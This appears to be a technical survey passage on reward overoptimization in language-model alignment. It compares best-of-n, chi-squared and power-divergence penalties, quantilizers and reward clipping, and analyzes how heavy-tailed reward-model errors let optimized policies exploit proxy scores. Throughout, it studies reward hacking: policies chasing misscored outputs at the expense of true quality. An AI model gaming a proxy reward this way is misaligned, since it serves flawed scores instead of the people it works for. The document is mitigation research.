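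Sorting the scores makes the second step easy. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with β = 0.1 and R = 1. If only the top two responses clear the cutoff, then (0.8 − c) + (0.9 − c) must equal 5 × 0.1, so c = 0.6. This lies between 0.5 and 0.8, which confirms that only the top two clear it. The algorithm then accepts a response scoring 0.8 with probability 0.5 and one scoring 0.9 with probability 0.75.

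The version of the algorithm in the proofs returns a fresh sample from the base policy if it accepts none of the n responses. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues returned the best-of-n response instead, and they used the same samples to find the cutoff and to choose a response.

The algorithm computes w directly from the score, without multiplying token probabilities, so the estimate doesn't become noisy for long responses the way it does in training.

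An example shows why extra samples do no harm. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 10% of the time. Correct answers score 0.9, one response in 2,000 is a wrong answer that scores 1, and all other wrong answers score 0. The error ε is 0.039, and a policy that returns only correct answers has a coverage C of 10. The table gives the chance of returning a correct answer. For InferenceTimePessimism, β is ε/√C, or about 0.012, and the cutoff is exact.

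| Samples n | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 49% |
| 50 | 97% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 99% |

Best-of-n returns the faulty answer whenever that answer is among its n samples. InferenceTimePessimism stops at the first response it accepts, after 18 draws on average, so it seldom reaches a response that appears once in 2,000 draws. More samples improve its estimate of the cutoff and make it less likely to run out of responses before accepting one, but they don't change its target distribution, which depends only on β. In best-of-n, n has to be large enough to find good answers but small enough to limit the damage from bad ones.

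### The guarantee and its cost in samples

Theorem 4.1 gives the regret of InferenceTimePessimism as at most of order

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

provided that n is at least a multiple of (R/β) log(R/(βε)). These are the same three terms as in the χPO theorem, for the same reasons. Setting β = ε/√C brings the regret down to order ε√C, which matches the lower bound. The next table compares the two methods for R = 1 and C = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

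| ε | InferenceTimePessimism, regret | InferenceTimePessimism, samples | Best-of-n, regret | Best-of-n, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 32 | 0.46 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 320 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 3,200 | 0.022 | 460 |

The better guarantee requires more samples per prompt, and some of this extra sampling is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that any method using fewer than about 1/ε samples has regret of at least order 1/n on some problem.

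The guarantee limits regret but does not ensure steady improvement. The paper points out that a policy that starts out better than the bound can still get worse as n grows, but not worse than the bound.

Rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the largest density ratio. At the same β, it can therefore need far more draws for the KL optimum than for the chi-squared optimum. If a developer instead chooses β separately for each so that their largest ratios match, both need about the same number of draws.

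### Results on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on about 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 harder problems from MATH. They generated about 20,000 responses per question from language models with two to seven billion parameters. They scored the responses with four reward models, ranging in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (eight billion).

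With OASST on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell below the base model's, while InferenceTimePessimism kept improving. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base model on GSM8K, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-n second. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples. Standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.1.

| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
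|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

The pattern was similar on the other tasks. Across the 44 combinations in the paper's tables, InferenceTimePessimism scored higher than Best-of-n in 20 of the 22 that used OASST or Gemma-RM, while Best-of-n scored higher in 14 of the 22 that used Llama-RM or ARMO-RM. Many of these differences are smaller than their standard errors. A small trial on open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to show which method was better.

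The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because β was tuned for each of its results, while best-of-n always used all 8,192 samples. When n was tuned as well, Huang and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong rewards, for which theory predicts that tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal, and expect a larger difference in tasks such as grading whole proofs. Sriraman and Block think tuned best-of-n mostly did better in the same experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Block is an author of both papers.

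Hsu and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1,024 samples and found that InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. However, they describe its weights as proportional to the score, without the cutoff c. If their code also omits the cutoff, that omission might explain the early plateau, rather than the chi-squared penalty.

### Choosing β and the size of ε

InferenceTimePessimism requires choosing β instead of n. In the example with one faulty response in 2,000, the chance of a correct answer is 99% at β = 0.012 but about 50% at β = 0.2 and at β = 0.0001. At β = 0.00005, the algorithm always returns the faulty response. In the experiments, a range of β values reduced overoptimization, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning β.

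The best β also varies by prompt. At the same ε, the β derived from the theory is about 22 times larger for a question that the base policy answers correctly half the time than for one that it answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who uses a single β for all prompts will be too cautious on some and not cautious enough on others.

For realistic reward models, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. On a problem that the base policy solves 10% of the time, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires ε² to be at most 0.001, even if the constant factor is 1. The variance of correctness on that problem is 0.09, so the reward model would have to account for about 99% of that variance. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound, as in the example, where the bound is at least 0.12 and the regret is 0.01.

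The algorithm also needs R, the highest possible score. If R is very large because of a few extreme scores, the acceptance probability (U − c)/(R − c) is tiny for ordinary responses, so the algorithm rarely accepts anything. A developer can set R lower and always accept responses that score above it. This caps the density ratio, so the average error stays finite, as it does under best-of-n, even if the error's variance is infinite.

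### Measuring success by win rate

Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong goal, because people usually compare responses rather than score them. They measure a policy by its win rate against the base policy, and the reward model's error by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithm. They also prove that the chi-squared optimum can do arbitrarily worse than a quantilizer, even with the best β.

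The chi-squared optimum depends on the sizes of the scores, while the win rate depends only on their order. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have correct scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.001, and the other is the worst but scores 1. Making β small enough to noticeably favor the better ordinary responses also puts most of the probability on the misscored one, so no β raises the win rate above 50%. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% wins about 94% of the time.

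This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee. The best response in the example is worth only 0.001, so the chi-squared policy loses almost nothing in average true reward. Applying the chi-squared formula to ranks instead of scores would solve the problem, because the faulty response would then rank only slightly above the best ordinary ones.

### Penalizing responses one at a time

The chi-squared optimum gives the same density ratio to any two responses with the same score, even if one is typical and the other is atypical. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls this approach too conservative because it also holds back good atypical responses. Its alternative, introduced in the previous section, uses a second network to lower the scores of atypical responses.

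The experiments used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. The second model was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives the highest accuracy across all sample counts, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
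| Lowest penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. A chi-squared policy could not have found those responses from the scores alone. But these results compare the penalty only with best-of-n, so they don't show whether InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative in practice.

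## Does another divergence remove the failure or move it?

A different divergence removes one failure and only moves another. If the penalty grows with a high enough power of the density ratio, a policy cannot gain unlimited proxy reward while barely moving from the base policy. But if the proxy's error has a heavier tail than true quality, the gain in true quality still falls to zero at small β, whatever the power. The reward models measured so far look mostly light-tailed, though ordinary-sized samples provide little evidence about the rare outputs that training favors.

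### The heaviest tail each penalty can withstand

The chi-squared calculation for Pareto errors extends to the whole power family with p above 1. The policy is the same: it raises the probability of an error above t from t^(−α) to g/t, so the density ratio in the tail is w = g t^(α−1) and the proxy gain stays at about gα/(α − 1). For large w, f_p(w) is about w^p/(p(p − 1)), so the divergence is about

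t^(−α) × w^p / (p(p − 1)) = g^p t^((p−1)α − p) / (p(p − 1)).

If α is below p/(p − 1), the exponent of t is negative and the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Letting g grow slowly at the same time gives the policy unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence. If α is above p/(p − 1), the divergence explodes instead. The table shows both cases for α = 2.5 and g = 1, where the policy gains about 1.7 in proxy reward. (The chi-squared row includes the factor 1/2.)

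| Penalty | Threshold p/(p − 1) | Divergence at t = 10⁴ | Divergence at t = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | none | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| p = 1.5 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Chi-squared (p = 2) | 2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| p = 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |

At α = p/(p − 1) exactly, this policy has the same divergence at every t, but another policy achieves the same gain with less divergence. It divides the extra probability among k ranges of error: from t to 2t, from 2t to 4t, and so on. Up to constants, each range contributes a gain of g/k and a divergence of (g/k)^p. The total divergence is about g^p/k^(p−1), which shrinks to zero as k grows, so the penalty fails at the threshold too.

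Above the threshold, no policy can exploit the tail this cheaply. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz. Let q = p/(p − 1), so that 1/p + 1/q = 1. For any policy,

E_π[|X|] = E₀[w|X|] ≤ (E₀[w^p])^(1/p) × (E₀[|X|^q])^(1/q).

The first factor equals (1 + p(p − 1)D)^(1/p), where D is the policy's divergence. For a Pareto error, the second factor is finite exactly when α exceeds q. The same inequality holds with U in place of X. If U has a finite q-th moment, its average grows at most like D^(1/p), which is slower than the penalty βD, so the penalized objective is bounded above at every β.

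Setting p = 2 gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from earlier sections. As p grows, q falls toward 1 and the inequality becomes the bound for a capped density ratio, which requires only a finite mean. As p falls toward 1, q grows without limit, which is why KL regularization fails for every Pareto tail.

Lognormal errors have finite moments of every order, so the bound is finite for any p above 1, but it can still be too large to be useful. For the lognormal error in the first section, the bound's second factor is exp(q/2), which is 2.7 for chi-squared, 12 at p = 1.25 and 245 at p = 1.1.

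### What the extra tolerance costs

A penalty that withstands heavier tails also gains less when the error is mild. Suppose the proxy reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The optimal density ratio is proportional to max(0, U − c)^(1/(p−1)), and it averages to 1 when

E₀[max(0, U − c)^(1/(p−1))] = (β/(p − 1))^(1/(p−1)).

For a high cutoff c = aσ, the left side shrinks roughly like exp(−a²/2). Solving for a shows that a²/2 is about log(σ/β)/(p − 1), so

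proxy gain ≈ σ √(2 log(σ/β)/(p − 1)).

The next table lists each penalty's exact gains, in units of σ, and the Pareto tails it withstands. The last row uses a cap of 100 and no other penalty, so its gain doesn't depend on β.

| Penalty | Pareto errors withstood | Gain at β = σ | β = 0.1σ | β = 0.01σ | β = 0.001σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | none | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| p = 1.5 | α above 3 | 0.88 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 4.57 |
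| Chi-squared | α above 2 | 0.82 | 1.83 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| p = 3 | α above 1.5 | 0.72 | 1.37 | 1.89 | 2.33 |
| Cap of 100 | α above 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Most of the difference between rows comes from how far the policies move at a given β. At β = 0.01σ, the policy for p = 3 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy, and a KL policy at that distance would gain 2.15σ. Relative to that gain, the loss is 12%, compared with 7% to 10% for chi-squared policies at similar distances. A developer who knew α would have some reason to choose a p only moderately above α/(α − 1), but nobody knows α with much confidence for a real reward model.

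### Strong optimization under any power

A finite limit on proxy reward doesn't protect the true gain. Let V be standard normal and let X be an independent Pareto error with α above p/(p − 1). Integration by parts, as in the chi-squared case, gives for a high cutoff

true gain ≈ (α − 1/(p − 1))/c.

At p = 2 this is (α − 1)/c, and for a cap it is α/c. The cutoff rises without limit as β falls or as a developer raises the cap, so the true gain approaches zero in every case. A higher p slows the decline, because the true gain is proportional to β^(1/(α(p − 1) − 1)). With α = 4, the true gain falls by a factor of ten when β falls by a factor of 10 at p = 1.5, 1,000 under chi-squared (p = 2), and 10 million at p = 3. With a cap, the same drop requires raising the cap by a factor of 10,000.

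The same thing happens for other distributions of V and other divergences, since the optimal density ratio never decreases as the proxy reward rises. Like the chi-squared policy, every such policy is a mixture of threshold policies, each of which samples only base outputs with U above some threshold t. If G(t) is the true gain of the policy with threshold t, the mixture's true gain is a weighted average of G(t). Changing the divergence or β changes the weights but not G(t).

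Kwa and colleagues prove that G(t) falls to zero at high thresholds when errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than V. Whenever G(t) falls to zero this way, any penalty that pushes the whole mixture to high thresholds loses the true gain. For every p above 1, this happens as β goes to zero.

The averaging argument also shows that no f-divergence penalty, at any β, can achieve a higher true gain than the best single threshold, which is a quantilizer with the right q. This holds even when error and quality depend on each other. In the earlier example with α = 3, the chi-squared policy's true gain peaks at 1.1, while sampling from the top 8% of base outputs gains about 1.3.

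A mixture can still be the better choice for a developer who doesn't know where G(t) peaks. In the earlier example with one faulty output in 1,000, best-of-1,000 kept part of its true gain, while the quantilizer with the same cap lost all of it.

The outcome reverses if true quality has the heavier tail. A very high proxy reward then usually reflects real quality, and G(t) keeps rising. But the moment threshold depends on the tail of U, whether that tail comes from quality or error. If quality had a Pareto tail with α = 1.8 and there were no error, the chi-squared objective would still have no maximum.

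### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia, smaller than Starling, and its scores for random token sequences were close to normally distributed. Under a Pareto tail, the estimate of 1/α should settle at a constant value, but it never did for Starling's scores on a chat model's responses. The only ambiguous result was the estimate of about 0.20 for Starling on random tokens.

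If that estimate is right, α = 5, and any penalty with p above 1.25 would avoid the failure. KL would fail, as would the p = 1.25 penalty that most of the χPO runs appear to have used.

These measurements are of U, while the theory concerns the error X. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed too. V and X could both be heavy-tailed and still add up to a light-tailed U, but they consider this unusual. Their search for high-scoring token sequences found no extreme rewards, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search cannot rule out a heavy tail. They also warn that future rewards may be heavier-tailed, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed.

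Huang and colleagues plotted the scores that four reward models gave to a two-billion-parameter model's answers to one GSM8K problem, separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Such a plot is closer to what a developer needs than a tail index, which they did not estimate, because it shows whether G(t) stays high at the top of the score distribution. With ARMO-RM, the largest of the four, the highest-scoring answer was correct, so best-of-n with enough samples would always return a correct answer. Huang and colleagues note that their chi-squared method may be too conservative in such cases, but a plot of a single problem can't show how common these cases are.

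Hsu and colleagues estimate a tail index for each prompt, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether α is above or below p/(p − 1), because the index describes bounded scores, which have finite moments of every order.

### What a sample can show about a tail

Kwa and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which takes the scores above a high threshold and averages log(score/threshold). For a Pareto tail with tail index α, this average is 1/α. For a lighter tail, the average is still positive and falls slowly as the threshold rises. The top 1% of exponentially distributed scores give an average of about 0.18, so an average of 0.20 is weak evidence for a Pareto tail with α = 5.

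*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates mislead. The paper studies toxicity scores, not reward models, but the statistical problem is the same. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a language model's input appeared to raise 1/α from 0.69 to 0.97. Each estimate used the 100 highest scores, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

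Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in 1/α takes at least 1,570 extreme scores per condition, or about 31,400 prompts if the top 5% count as extreme. By the same formula, an estimate of 1/α = 0.20 from 100 extreme scores has a standard error of 0.12, so a light tail (1/α = 0) and a Pareto tail with α = 2.3 (1/α ≈ 0.43) would both be within two standard errors of the estimate.

The scale of the scores also affects the tail estimate. On raw toxicity probabilities, Zhou's fits gave a 1/α of 0.9 to 1.2, which would indicate a heavy tail, even though a probability cannot exceed 1 and so cannot have one. Scores clustered near the maximum had distorted the fit. After Zhou converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), the estimates for the top 1% ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, which indicates a light tail. A developer should therefore measure the tail on the scale that training will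 use, and treat a heavy-tailed reading on a bounded scale as an error.

Even an accurate estimate applies to unseen outputs only if the tail continues in the same way. Suppose a developer checks 30,000 base outputs and finds none with a certain kind of fault. With 95% confidence, the base policy produces that fault less than once in 10,000 samples. The table gives the largest share of a new policy's outputs that could have the fault under each limit on divergence. To make the limits comparable, each is set so that sampling from the top 1% of base outputs just meets it.

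| Limit on | Largest share of faulty outputs |
|---|---|
| KL divergence (4.6 nats) | 57% |
| Power divergence, p = 1.5 | 21% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 10% |
| Power divergence, p = 3 | 5% |
| Density ratio (cap of 100) | 1% |

These figures don't depend on the size of the errors or the shape of the tail, so they are a reason to prefer a higher p even when a reward model's measured scores look Gaussian.

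### Bounding the reward instead

A developer can also keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Taking the square root of a Pareto reward doubles its tail index, and taking the logarithm makes its tail exponential. (Zhang and colleagues went in the opposite direction when they raised scores to high powers.)

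Changing the divergence amounts to a transformation of this kind. The optimum under the penalty with power p is also the KL optimum for the altered reward

(β/(p − 1)) log(1 + (p − 1)(U − λ)/β),

as long as the quantity inside the logarithm is positive. At p = 2, this is the conversion given earlier for chi-squared.

Transforming the scores without changing their order has the same weakness as changing the divergence. Passing every score through a logistic curve, for example, keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a KL optimum exists at every β. But higher scores remain slightly better, and a small enough β makes that difference decisive. In the Pareto example with α = 3, scores above roughly log(1/β) are effectively tied. At β = 0.0001 that level is about 9 and the true gain is about 0.3. The gain keeps falling slowly as β shrinks.

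Clipping stops the decline because it creates real ties. If every score above B counts as B, then as β goes to zero the policy samples evenly from all outputs that score at least B, and the true gain settles at G(B). In the same example, clipping at 3.1 keeps the gain at about 1.3 however small β becomes, while clipping at 71 leaves only 0.04. The developer now has to choose B carefully instead of β, and finding the best B generally requires true scores for some high-scoring outputs.

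Clipping gives all outputs above the threshold the same reward, so the policy is no longer trained to prefer excellent outputs over good ones. With independent Gaussian error and a clip at two standard deviations, the proxy gain, measured on the original scale, cannot exceed 2.37σ. Without the clip, a KL-regularized policy passes that level at a KL divergence of 2.8 nats and keeps gaining, with true reward rising in proportion.

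Clipping the reward loses more when true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its reward were clipped. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1. Language-model rewards like those of Ziegler and colleagues have no built-in maximum, so clipping them could introduce an error.

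The limit also has to apply to each output separately. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead passes the average proxy reward through a bounded function before subtracting the KL penalty. When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the bounded term close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence. Every nearly optimal policy then stays close to the base policy and achieves almost no gain in true reward.
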